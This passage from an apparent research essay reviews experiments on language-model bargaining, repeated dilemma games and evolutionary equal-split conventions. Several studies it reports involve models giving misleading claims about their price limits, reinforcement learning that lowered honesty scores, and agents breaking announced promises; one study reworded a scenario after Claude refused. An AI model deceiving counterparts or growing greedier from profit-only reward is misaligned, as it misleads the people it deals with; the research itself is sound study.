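Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how often such claims work across ten groceries, such as rice, salt and bananas. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same model, had up to six rounds. In each round, they simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint.

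The experiment varied whether both sides, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's limit. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from. For bread, the seller's limit was between \$1.20 and \$2.35, and the buyer's was between \$2.35 and \$3.50. These ranges constrained the lies, because a bread seller who claimed a cost of \$3 would contradict what the buyer had read.

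GPT-5.2 then rated each side's honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, given the conversation and both sides' true limits. An honesty score of 0 meant an outright lie about one's limit, 1 meant misleading claims that weren't technically false, 2 meant only keeping quiet, and 4 meant helping the other side against one's own interest. A credulity score of 0 meant ignoring or disputing everything the other side said, 2 meant questioning claims that one couldn't check, and 4 meant complete trust.

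Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, so they typically misled without quite lying. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, which is slightly on the trusting side. Standard theory predicts that the informed side should take most of the surplus. The informed side in fact got less than half with every model, even though nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal:

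| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

When both sides knew both limits, the seller got between 43% and 50%, so misleading claims came with a smaller share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's opening offers acted as anchors.

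A simple calculation gives nearly the same result without any lies. Assume that each side opens with the best price it thinks the other could accept, and that they then meet halfway. Take a bread seller with a limit of \$1.78 and a buyer with a limit of \$2.93, both in the middle of their ranges. If only the seller knows both limits, it opens at \$2.93, the most the buyer can pay. The buyer opens at \$1.20, the lowest the seller's limit could be. They meet at about \$2.06, which gives the seller only 25% of the surplus. If both sides know both limits, or neither knows the other's, the same rule gives an even split, which is roughly what most of the models reached.

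So the informed side may lose because its knowledge stops it from making an extreme opening offer. The uninformed side can ask for something impossible without realising it, and its opponent moves towards that offer. This explanation relies on the habit of meeting halfway that GPT-4 showed in 2024. The models in this experiment surely don't meet exactly halfway, but the private reasoning in the bread sale mentions opening low or high to anchor.

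The experiment didn't include an honest seller with the same information and the same offers, so the results don't show that lying is useless. A seller could gain 10 points of surplus by lying and still lose 30 by opening too modestly. Instructing one copy of the seller to keep silent about its costs and another to overstate them, with identical prices, would isolate the effect of lying.

### Training for profit

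Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to earn more. The reward was the trained model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no term for lying. In these runs, the trained model knew both sides' limits, while the other side, an untrained copy, knew only its own.

Training worked, at least on price. The trained buyer cut the price by 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. There were two trained sellers, which came from slightly different training methods (called GRPO and CISPO):

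| Change from the untrained seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a fraction of the surplus | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's average gain, failures included | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| Buyer's average gain, failures included | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| Share of negotiations that ended in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer, which had been taking 63% of the surplus, now lost money on average. Yet this seller earned less than the GRPO seller because it lost more deals. It raised its own average by 18 points and cut the buyer's by 66, so most of what the buyer lost did not go to the seller.

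The gains also didn't carry over to every situation. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained sellers still got higher prices, but their average earnings fell by 10 points with GRPO and 28 points with CISPO, because they had learned to demand too much from a buyer whose limit they couldn't see. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the seller got a larger share of the surplus, but more deals failed, which in some conditions destroyed up to 14% of it.

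This is good evidence that rewarding profit alone can make a bargainer greedier, but weaker evidence that it makes the model more deceptive. In one negotiation over salt, the untrained seller said it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for \$5.50. After training on both roles, the seller said it was looking for a fair price that benefited both sides and asked for \$7.00, which was above the buyer's limit of \$6.17. The wording hardly differed, but the judge gave the untrained seller 2 out of 4 for honesty and the trained one 0. Some of the measured fall in honesty may therefore reflect higher prices rather than more deceptive wording. The trained model and the buyer it exploited were also both small and had reasoning turned off. A stronger buyer would presumably refuse to pay more than its limit.

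### Instructions or a stronger model?

An owner who wants a better price can rewrite the instructions or pay for a better model. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, the two mattered about equally. Average prices for sellers ranged from 43.6 to 56.0 depending on the persona, and from 40.1 to 55.1 depending on the model. For buyers, both ranges were about six units wide. The effect of instructions also depends on the model. Changing the persona affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost twice as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4 could turn an instruction to sabotage into suitable proposals, but GPT-3.5 couldn't.

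The best evidence from real trades suggests that results depend on the model. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each volunteer had a budget of \$100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

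The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about \$20. A broken folding bike sold for \$38 with Haiku as the seller and \$65 with Opus. When every agent ran on Opus, the seller suggested \$75, the buyer countered with \$55, and the seller proposed splitting the difference.

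Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on prices. Sellers who asked for tough negotiation got about \$6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about \$26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about \$1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid \$0.56 more than others, which could also be chance.

Instructions may still matter. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own negotiating style, and people who ask for aggression may differ in what they sell and how much they want for it. The estimates are also imprecise. The reported p-value implies an uncertainty of about \$4 in either direction around the buyers' \$0.56. The data therefore can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers \$3, more than they saved by having Opus.

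The type of instruction may matter too. Models in the persona experiment had instructions to be cutthroat throughout and push for every unit, while the Anthropic employees described their wishes in an interview of under ten minutes. Opus 4.5 is also newer than any model in that experiment, and may already bargain well enough to gain less from such instructions. Both explanations are guesses, and randomly assigning aggressive instructions in a market like this one would test them.

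The owners of the weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Someone whose agent regularly gives up a tenth of the price probably wouldn't find out from the deals alone, so they might never think to change the instructions or the model.

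In larger markets, being quick may matter more than being tough. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and place orders. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. This finding concerns who gets the sale, not how the two sides divide the surplus. But a customer's agent that takes the first proposal also gives up its best protection against a greedy seller, which is a competing offer. A seller that replies first could then charge a high price without haggling or lying.

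## Does the yielding grow when the same parties bargain repeatedly?

In most of the negotiations so far, the parties made a single deal and never met again. But a shop's purchasing agent may negotiate with the same supplier every month. Repetition could help an accommodating model, because refusing a bad deal this month might bring a better one next month. It could also hurt the model, because a supplier who has won 70% once knows what to ask for next time.

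Researchers have barely tested which effect is larger. They have mostly studied repeated play in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, in which many recent models quickly stop cooperating with a partner who exploits them. But unlike retaliating in the prisoner's dilemma, refusing a greedy offer in a negotiation usually means losing money.

### Ten rounds against a demand of 70

Suppose two parties play ten rounds of the Nash demand game, with a new pot of 100 tokens each time. One party, the hard bargainer, always demands 70. The other, the resister, demands 50 for the first $k$ rounds, so both get nothing, and then yields by demanding 30. The hard bargainer earns $70(10-k)$ in total and the resister earns $30(10-k)$. Ten equal splits would have given each 500.

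| Rounds of resistance | Hard bargainer's total | Resister's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 |
| 1 | 630 | 270 |
| 2 | 560 | 240 |
| 3 | 490 | 210 |
| 4 | 420 | 180 |

If the other party refuses for two rounds, the hard bargainer still earns 560, more than it would from equal splits. After three refusals, it earns 490, slightly less than equal splits would give. A hard bargainer that foresaw three refusals would do better to ask for half from the start.

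The resister loses 30 tokens with each refusal, so if it yields after three refusals, it ends up with 210 instead of the 300 it could have had by yielding immediately. Resisting earns more only if it changes the hard bargainer's demand. If the hard bargainer switches to 50 after the third refusal, the resister earns 50 in each of the last seven rounds, or 350 in total. Resisting for three rounds and then yielding if nothing has changed is therefore better than yielding at once only if the chance of a switch is above about 64%, and that chance is zero against a program with a fixed demand.

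The hard bargainer's past losses are no reason for it to switch either. After three refusals, it can earn 490 from the remaining rounds if the resister now gives in for good, or 350 from equal splits. If the resister will either give in now or never, the hard bargainer should keep demanding 70 as long as it thinks giving in is more than about 71% likely, the same threshold as before the first round. Refusals help only by lowering its estimate of that likelihood, but a hard bargainer that has tested the same model in private may already know that it gives in after two refusals.

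The greedier the demand, the more refusals it takes to make it unprofitable. Over $N$ rounds, a demand of $d$ earns less than equal splits once

$$k>N\left(1-\frac{50}{d}\right).$$

With ten rounds, resisting a demand of 60 tokens takes two refusals and resisting a demand of 90 takes five. The resister loses 40 tokens per refusal in the first case and only 10 in the second, so the total loss is 80 tokens for a demand of 60 and 50 for a demand of 90. The loss is highest for a demand of 70, at 90 tokens, because a moderately greedy partner still offers enough to be worth taking.

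A party risks less by refusing an offer within a single negotiation, where the two sides can try again over the same pot. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) reports that opponents accepted 83% of one agent's first-round offers of exactly half the pot, but only 61% of other agents' offers of 48%. The agents didn't face the same set of opponents, which may account for part of the gap. Still, many opponents seem to have held out for half while they could still get a better offer. This is only weak evidence that they would do so if each refusal destroyed a pot.

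### After a partner defects

Affonso measured how models respond to bad treatment in ten games that set private gain against the common good, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. For each model, the analysis compares how often it cooperated in the round after its opponent cooperated with how often it did so in the round after its opponent defected. Seven of the 25 models show the range:

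| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, but it cooperated after only about 8 of the 179 defections it faced. A model that starts by cooperating is therefore not necessarily easy to exploit. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If Opus's average rates held in that game, an opponent who always defected would get about 1.2 points per round after the first, compared with about 2.8 for one who always cooperated.

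With Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, the same calculation gives about 1.9 points per round for defecting and 0.4 for cooperating. Affonso concludes that any counterpart could learn to exploit the model by defecting. But the rates combine ten games, and Llama might just cooperate more in games where its opponents defect more, without reacting to any particular defection.

The result also depends on the set-up. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B played the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself and cooperated in nearly every round once it could see the previous round. The prompt told models to aim for long-term rewards and gave a 99% chance of another round, whereas Affonso's games had a known end.

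### Retaliating and refusing

Opus almost never cooperates after the other player defects, but this is weak evidence that it would hold out for half in a negotiation. The best response to a defector is to defect, whereas the best response to a fixed demand of 70 is to ask for 30. A model that cared only about its payoff in the current round would also almost never cooperate after a defection, and a hard bargainer could still take 70 from it every time.

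Players who know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last can defect in it without fear of punishment. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, while Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. The demand game lacks this incentive, because a final demand of 70 gets nothing if the partner asks for 50. Raising a demand in the last round helps only against a partner who has already learned to ask for less.

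Dilemma games are better evidence of softness than of toughness. A model that keeps cooperating with a defector gives up points every round, so it has probably either failed to notice the pattern or chosen not to act on it. Either failing would also make it easy to exploit in a negotiation. But a model that defects in return might still yield when yielding is in its interest. Even evidence of softness needs some caution, because models' cooperation rates didn't predict their demands in Affonso's data.

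The game of chicken is a better stand-in because, as in bargaining, the best response to an opponent who never gives way is to yield. Most of Affonso's models almost always swerved, so an opponent who always drove straight would probably have won nearly every round. This is the closest thing in the data to repeated yielding, but it doesn't show whether the yielding grew, because the models were so cautious on average that most of them probably swerved from the start.

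The best evidence should come from Affonso's ten-round Nash demand games, but the analysis summarises each match by the average and standard deviation of the model's demands. These figures don't show whether the demands rose or fell. A model that asks for 50 for five rounds and then 30 for five rounds has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and so does a model that asks for 30 and then 50 for five rounds each. The first model may have been worn down, while the second may have learned to ask for more.

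The fixed opponents in the bargaining games weren't designed to wear a model down. Affonso gave the prisoner's dilemma 13 scripted opponents, including one that always defects, but describes those in the bargaining games as following the equilibrium demand, which in the demand game probably means asking for half. The public dataset includes every round, so other researchers could check whether a model's demands fell when another model kept asking for more than half.

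### Does trust return after a betrayal?

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied trust between models in six five-player games, each lasting ten rounds. In every round, each agent privately planned its move, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. After seeing everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, each agent rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and could read its own scores in the next round.

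The clearest case of exploitation came from the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. The expensive meal is always better for the person who orders it, because the others pay most of the extra cost. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. One Llama 4 Maverick playing with four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82 per round, while the GPT-5.2 copies averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude copies averaged 2.62.

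These averages imply how often Llama gave in by ordering cheaply. The reported payoffs fit a rule in which a diner gets 3 for a cheap meal or 8 for an expensive one, minus 1.2 for every expensive meal at the table. If the other four always order expensively, Llama earns 2 by doing the same and loses 1.8 by ordering cheaply. Under that assumption, an average of 0.82 means Llama ordered cheaply in about 31% of rounds, and an average of 0.02 means it did so in about 52%. The majority's averages fit these estimates almost exactly.

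With copies of itself, Llama ordered cheaply almost every time, so it did become less cooperative with partners who took advantage of it, but not nearly enough to protect itself. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. Ordering cheaply was never a best response, unlike yielding to a demand of 70, so this mistake lowered Llama's payoff.

Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk, the game theorists' term for statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. One result supports this. When Llama announced last, after hearing the other four, its average among the GPTs fell to 0.23, which implies that it ordered cheaply in about 47% of rounds instead of 31%. But when Llama played with copies of itself, it broke its own announcements 98% of the time, usually by promising an expensive order and then placing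 a cheap one. So Llama may not be taking others at their word, and may just be strongly inclined to order cheaply.

Trust returned in some groups. In the public goods game, groups of Claudes broke nearly all their promises in the first round and about 8% in the last, and their average trust score rose from 1.00 to 4.19. Groups of GPTs in the diner's dilemma kept breaking their promises, and their scores stayed between 1.0 and 1.2. So distrust lasted because the deception continued, not because of the bad start. Everyone in these groups had broken promises, though, so it is unclear whether a victim would forgive an exploiter as readily.

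However, a high trust score doesn't imply good treatment. When Claude and GPT dined together, both at first promised to order cheaply and then ordered expensively. By the fourth round, both were announcing their expensive orders honestly, and trust had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0, although everyone had earned 2 in every round. The scores measured whether partners did what they announced, so a bargainer who openly demands 70 every month would count as perfectly trustworthy.

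*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested longer relationships between smaller models. Despite its name, the game had the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma, so two players who both stole still got 1 point each. Four small open models took on 20 personas, such as a vengeful young man and a woman who still trusts people after clients cheated her. They chatted in Portuguese and played with GPT-4.1 mini in 160 games of 15 rounds.

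Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one stole from the other in fewer than 11%. The models phi4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games. Google's two Gemma models varied more and sometimes followed a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until the first betrayal and never again.

This is weak evidence that phi4 and Ministral are forgiving. If a partner never steals, a model that always splits, one that copies its partner's last move, and one that steals forever after a single theft all play 15 identical rounds. GPT-4.1 mini rarely stole from a player who was splitting, so in many of the "always split" games the model was probably never betrayed. A partner scripted to steal once, for example in the fifth round, and split afterwards would distinguish the three strategies.

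### Longer memories

Whether a model forgives also depends on how much of the past it can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had seven open models play copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds, and let them see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. In one of the largest declines, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

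Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long history keeps both in view for many rounds, which prompts more of both. To test whether the length or the content of the history was responsible, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content mattered.

Exploitation may therefore stop counting against a partner once the model can no longer see it. A partner who can influence the record, for example by supplying a friendly summary of past deals, might also regain the model's trust without earning it. Nobody has tested this in a negotiation, but it would be easy to try.

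Liu and colleagues also paired agents that could see two rounds with agents that could see 80. In the trust game, in which one player hands over money in the hope of getting some back, the short-memory version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout cooperated 28 percentage points more than its long-memory partner. Liu and colleagues present short memory as a useful form of forgiveness. It often is useful for the group, since two short-memory agents cooperated more than a mixed pair. But in the mixed pair, the short-memory agent's owner bore the loss when the other side didn't return its cooperation.

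Reasoning made the models less forgiving. In the game where the effect was largest, Llama 3.3 70B, with 80 rounds in view, cooperated in every round when it answered without written reasoning but in only 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. Reasoning also roughly halved the rate at which Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted offers worse than its outside option. Reasoning may therefore protect models from exploitation in both bargaining and dilemma games, although in dilemma games it can also prevent cooperation that would have benefited everyone.

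It is unclear whether a long history would make a model yield more or less in a negotiation. If it made models less forgiving, they would refuse greedy demands more often, and both sides would lose the pot more often. But Liu and colleagues describe many of the models as following their history, and a model that did this in the demand game might repeat whatever division it saw. Ten rounds of 70–30 splits would then make another more likely in the eleventh.

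### The missing experiment

Researchers have collected a great deal of data on repeated dilemmas. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a study from King's College London and the University of Oxford with seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and more than 30,000 decisions. Studies of repeated bargaining over a surplus are much rarer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested agents that had no memory of previous negotiations. They tried letting models learn from earlier games but found it too expensive to do at scale.

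A simple test would be easy to run, because each player in the Nash demand game names only one number per round. A program would demand 70 in each of ten rounds against a model that can see the history, and the experimenter would count how many times the model refuses before it yields. If the model yields within two rounds, the demand is profitable. A second program would lower its demand to 50 after three refusals, to test whether models hold out long enough to benefit when resistance works.

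The same pair would then play ten more rounds, with the first ten still in view, to test whether yielding grows. A control group would play the second ten against a new partner. If models gave in sooner to the old partner than to the new one, they would have learned to yield to that partner. If they gave in sooner to both than they had in the first ten rounds, facing one hard bargainer would have made them yield more easily to the next.

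## Can an equal-split convention survive hard bargainers?

How much a hard bargainer can get depends on what everyone else in the market expects. A supplier that gets a 70% share from one shop will struggle to do so again if most shops insist on half. A bargaining convention is a division that partners in a population expect of each other and keep to, and the equal split is the best-known example. People who play the Nash demand game for money in experiments always split it equally, according to *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999).

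Evolutionary game theory explains fairly well how an equal-split convention could arise and why greedy newcomers usually fail to break it. But the explanation assumes that people who ask for half never settle for less. If many of them do, hard bargainers can move in and stay.

### Why the equal split usually wins

In a version of the demand game that O'Connor uses, two players divide 10 units and each asks for 3, 5 or 7. Both get what they ask for if their requests total 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. If everybody asks for 5, a newcomer who asks for 7 earns nothing and one who asks for 3 earns 3. Both earn less than the 5 that the others earn from each other, so nobody has a reason to copy them.

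However, another outcome is also stable. If 43% of the population asks for 3 and 57% asks for 7, both groups average 3. A newcomer who asks for 5 reaches a deal only with those who ask for 3, and averages about 2.1. This population earns 40% less than it could, but nobody can do better by changing alone.

Alexander and Skyrms simulated a large population dividing ten dimes. Players met at random, and demands that earned more than average became more common. With random pairing alone, the population settled on equal splits from only 62% of 100,000 random starting points, though this was still the most common outcome. In another 27% of runs, it ended up as a mix of players asking for 4 dimes and players asking for 6, and in 9% as a mix of 3 and 7. More lopsided mixes were rare.

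The economist Peyton Young strengthened the case in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993) and related work. In his model, players occasionally experiment or make mistakes, which can move a population from one stable state to another. As mistakes become rarer, the fraction of time the population spends at the equal split approaches 100%.

In the 3/5/7 game, accidents are much more likely to create the equal-split convention than to destroy it. In the unequal mix, asking for 5 becomes the best choice once about 17% of the population has switched from 7 to 5. When everyone asks for 5, at least 40% would have to stop at the same time before any other demand earned more.

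But the accidents might take an extremely long time to happen. Alexander and Skyrms consider 10,000 people stuck in the mix of 4s and 6s. To escape it, 1,334 of the 3,333 people who ask for 6 would have to try 5 at the same moment. If 1% of those 3,333 experimented at any one time, that would be only about 33 people.

Equal splits spread faster when players have fixed neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a grid, where each played with the eight around it and then copied the most successful. Equal splits took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. The exceptions all began with fewer than 17 players who asked for half. When players had new strangers as neighbours each generation, the figure fell back to about 70%, so the higher rate depended on fixed neighbourhoods. Inside a patch of players who ask for half, everyone gets what they ask for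 from every neighbour, and the players at the edge copy them.

Skyrms found in his own earlier model that the unequal outcome also disappears if players are slightly more likely to meet others using the same strategy. In the 3/5/7 game, players would have to meet their own strategy about 17% of the time on top of chance meetings. He called this only "the beginning of an explanation" of where our concept of justice came from.

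### Adding accommodators

Everyone who asks for 5 in these models is a strict equal-splitter, who would rather get nothing than accept 3. The language models in the earlier sections often behave differently, so the following made-up example replaces some of the strict equal-splitters with accommodators. Hard bargainers always ask for 7. Accommodators ask for 5 from a fair partner and 3 from a hard bargainer, which assumes they can recognise a hard bargainer before they name their demand.

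| A player who is a… | earns from a strict equal-splitter | from an accommodator | from a hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equal-splitter | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Accommodator | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Hard bargainer | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Let $a$ be the fraction of the population that accommodates and $h$ the fraction that bargains hard. With random pairing, the average earnings are

$$\text{strict}=5-5h,\qquad \text{accommodating}=5-2h,\qquad \text{hard}=7a.$$

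Without hard bargainers, the other two types behave identically and both earn 5, so nothing stops their proportions from drifting. As long as accommodators make up less than 5/7 of the population (about 71%), any hard bargainer who appears earns less than 5 and dies out. Once accommodators drift above that share, a hard bargainer earns more than everyone else and spreads.

The drift also favors accommodators. Whenever hard bargainers are present, accommodators earn more than strict equal-splitters, because they get 3 from a hard bargainer and strict equal-splitters get nothing. Each failed invasion therefore leaves slightly more accommodators. If the population starts half strict and half accommodating, and types spread in proportion to what they earn, about twenty failed invasions, each by 1% of the population, are enough to bring accommodators to the threshold. Young's argument relies on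 many people making a mistake at the same time, but here small steps can undermine the convention, and none of them lowers the earnings of the people taking them.

Hard bargainers then spread until they earn no more than accommodators. With only those two types left, $7(1-h)=5-2h$, so $h=0.4$ and the population is 40% hard bargainers and 60% accommodators. Each type earns 4.2 on average instead of 5. The 0.8 loss comes from the 16% of meetings in which two hard bargainers meet and both get nothing. A strict equal-splitter who enters this population earns only 3, so strict equal-splitters can't restore the old convention by entering one at a time.

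Individual owners have no reason to prevent this. In a market with a few hard bargainers, an accommodating agent earns more than a strict one. But each additional accommodator makes hard bargaining more profitable, which later harms everyone.

### Recognising a hard bargainer

The illustration depends on accommodators recognising whether a partner is a hard bargainer. In the demand game, both players name their demands at the same time, so an accommodator would need to know the partner's reputation or have met it before. In ordinary haggling, an accommodator can find this out by asking for half and being refused, as long as there is another round.

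If accommodators recognise a hard bargainer only some of the time and otherwise ask for 5, both sides get nothing whenever recognition fails. At a recognition rate below 71%, a hard bargainer earns less than 5 on average even if everyone else is an accommodator, so the convention survives. At 80%, a hard bargainer earns more than 5 once accommodators make up about 89% of the population, compared with 71% when recognition is perfect.

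Mistakes in the other direction matter more. An accommodator that mistakes a fair partner for a hard one asks for 3 when it could have had 5. If this happens in 5% of its meetings with fair partners, it earns 4.9 on average in a population without hard bargainers, while a strict equal-splitter earns 5. This difference removes the tie that allowed the drift. Accommodators now spread only while hard bargainers make up more than about 3% of the population, so an occasional hard bargainer is no longer enough to help them spread.

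Many language models seem to ask for less than an equal share even without a reason to. In Affonso's tests, Claude models asked for between 32% and 41% of the tokens on average. In a population that splits equally, a model that always asks for 3.5 out of 10 gets 3.5 while its rivals get 5, and an owner who noticed would replace it. Owners may not notice, though, and a low demand that goes uncorrected is at least as useful to a hard bargainer as one the owner recognises. In Anthropic's market, employees with weaker agents rated their deals as just as fair as other employees did.

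### Do hard bargainers drive each other out?

The best argument that the convention will survive is that two hard bargainers can't make a deal with each other, so each earns less as their numbers grow. In the illustration, this only stops their spread at 40%. Eliminating them requires that they meet each other more often than they would by chance.

Having players tend to meet their own kind, which worked for Skyrms, is less effective when there are accommodators. Meeting their own kind 17% of the time on top of chance meetings is enough to break up the mix of 3s and 7s, but with accommodators it only lowers the share of hard bargainers from 40% to about 19%. Players must meet their own kind about 29% of the time on top of chance meetings to keep hard bargainers out of a population of accommodators.

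Fixed neighbours contain hard bargainers better. On the grid that Alexander and Skyrms used, where each player copies its most successful neighbour, a single hard bargainer among accommodators earns 7 from each of its eight neighbours, or 56 in total. Each neighbour earns 38, so all eight copy it. The nine hard bargainers then mostly face each other. The one in the middle earns nothing, and the ones at the corners earn 35, less than the best-placed accommodator beside them. All but the middle one switch back and the cycle repeats, so hard bargaining never dies out or spreads beyond the block of nine. Among strict equal-splitters, the single hard bargainer would have earned nothing and vanished after one generation.

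In a real market, however, hard bargainers have good reason to avoid each other and look for partners who yield, which is easy if they can tell which model the other side is using. A bargainer that asks for 7 from accommodators and 5 from everyone else gets a deal with every partner, so it always does at least as well as a fair player. Strict equal-splitters earn 5 from it while accommodators earn only 3, so strictness spreads. A selective exploiter can therefore push a population back towards equal splits, while an indiscriminate one pushes it away.

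This works only if hard bargainers can see which agents are strict, which is Schelling's condition for a commitment to have any value. If they can't tell agents apart, they have to treat them all alike, and the first calculation applies. The "tough" strategy made the same kind of offer to every partner, and it had large regret against the wider field.

### Strategies written by language models

Nobody seems to have run the 3/5/7 game with evolving populations of language models, but Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on the prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for 1,000-round games. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, and GPT-4o turned them into programs. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario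 about academic researchers sharing their findings, so the experimenters changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

The strategies then competed in populations of 12 players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that type for every match. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced a randomly chosen player, and higher scorers were more likely to be copied. This continued until everyone had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population.

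In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive players took over when the models wrote their strategies from the standard prompt. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake.

| Model | Even start (chance: 33%) | Aggressive majority (chance: 67%) | Aggressive majority, with mistakes (chance: 67%) |
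|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |

Aggressive players never do better than chance in this table, and without mistakes they usually do much worse, even when they start as two thirds of the population. With other prompts, they did better than chance in six of the 48 conditions that Zúñiga Bolívar ran, by 3 to 10 percentage points. All six included mistakes and used strategies written by one of the two Gemini models. Three began with an even mix and three with an aggressive majority.

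When two of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies played each other, each earned 3.00 points per round. When an aggressive strategy played a cooperative one, both earned less, with 2.09 for the aggressive strategy and 1.55 for the cooperative one. Most of the cooperative strategies began by cooperating and then roughly copied their partner's last move, so they cooperated with aggressive partners in just 37% of rounds.

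The experiment is therefore a better test of strict equal-splitters than of accommodators. The cooperative strategies punish greedy partners, which raises their payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but would lose them 3 units per refusal in the bargaining game. If they had kept cooperating with aggressive strategies, the aggressive ones could have earned up to 5 per round and would have taken over. So the results support the claim that hard bargainers die out when their partners refuse them, but they don't show that language models will refuse when doing so lowers their own payoff.

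One result resembles the drift between strict equal-splitters and accommodators. Cooperative and neutral strategies earned almost the same, and which of them took over was close to random. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each took over in 49% of runs. The outcome didn't matter here, because neutral strategies punished aggression about as much as cooperative ones did. In a bargaining population, similar drift could decide whether any strict equal-splitters remain to refuse a demand of 7.

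Mistakes made aggressive takeovers more likely in almost every condition. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because victims can't be sure a defection was deliberate, so they hold back from retaliating. The same doubt should help a hard bargainer whose partner can't tell whether a high demand reflects greed or a high cost.

Aggression often became more successful when the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. In populations with an aggressive majority, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 59% of runs, up from 12% without rewriting. But the rewritten strategies were also less aggressive. They earned 2.43 per round from each other, compared with 1.00 before, so a population they took over was not much worse off than a cooperative one.

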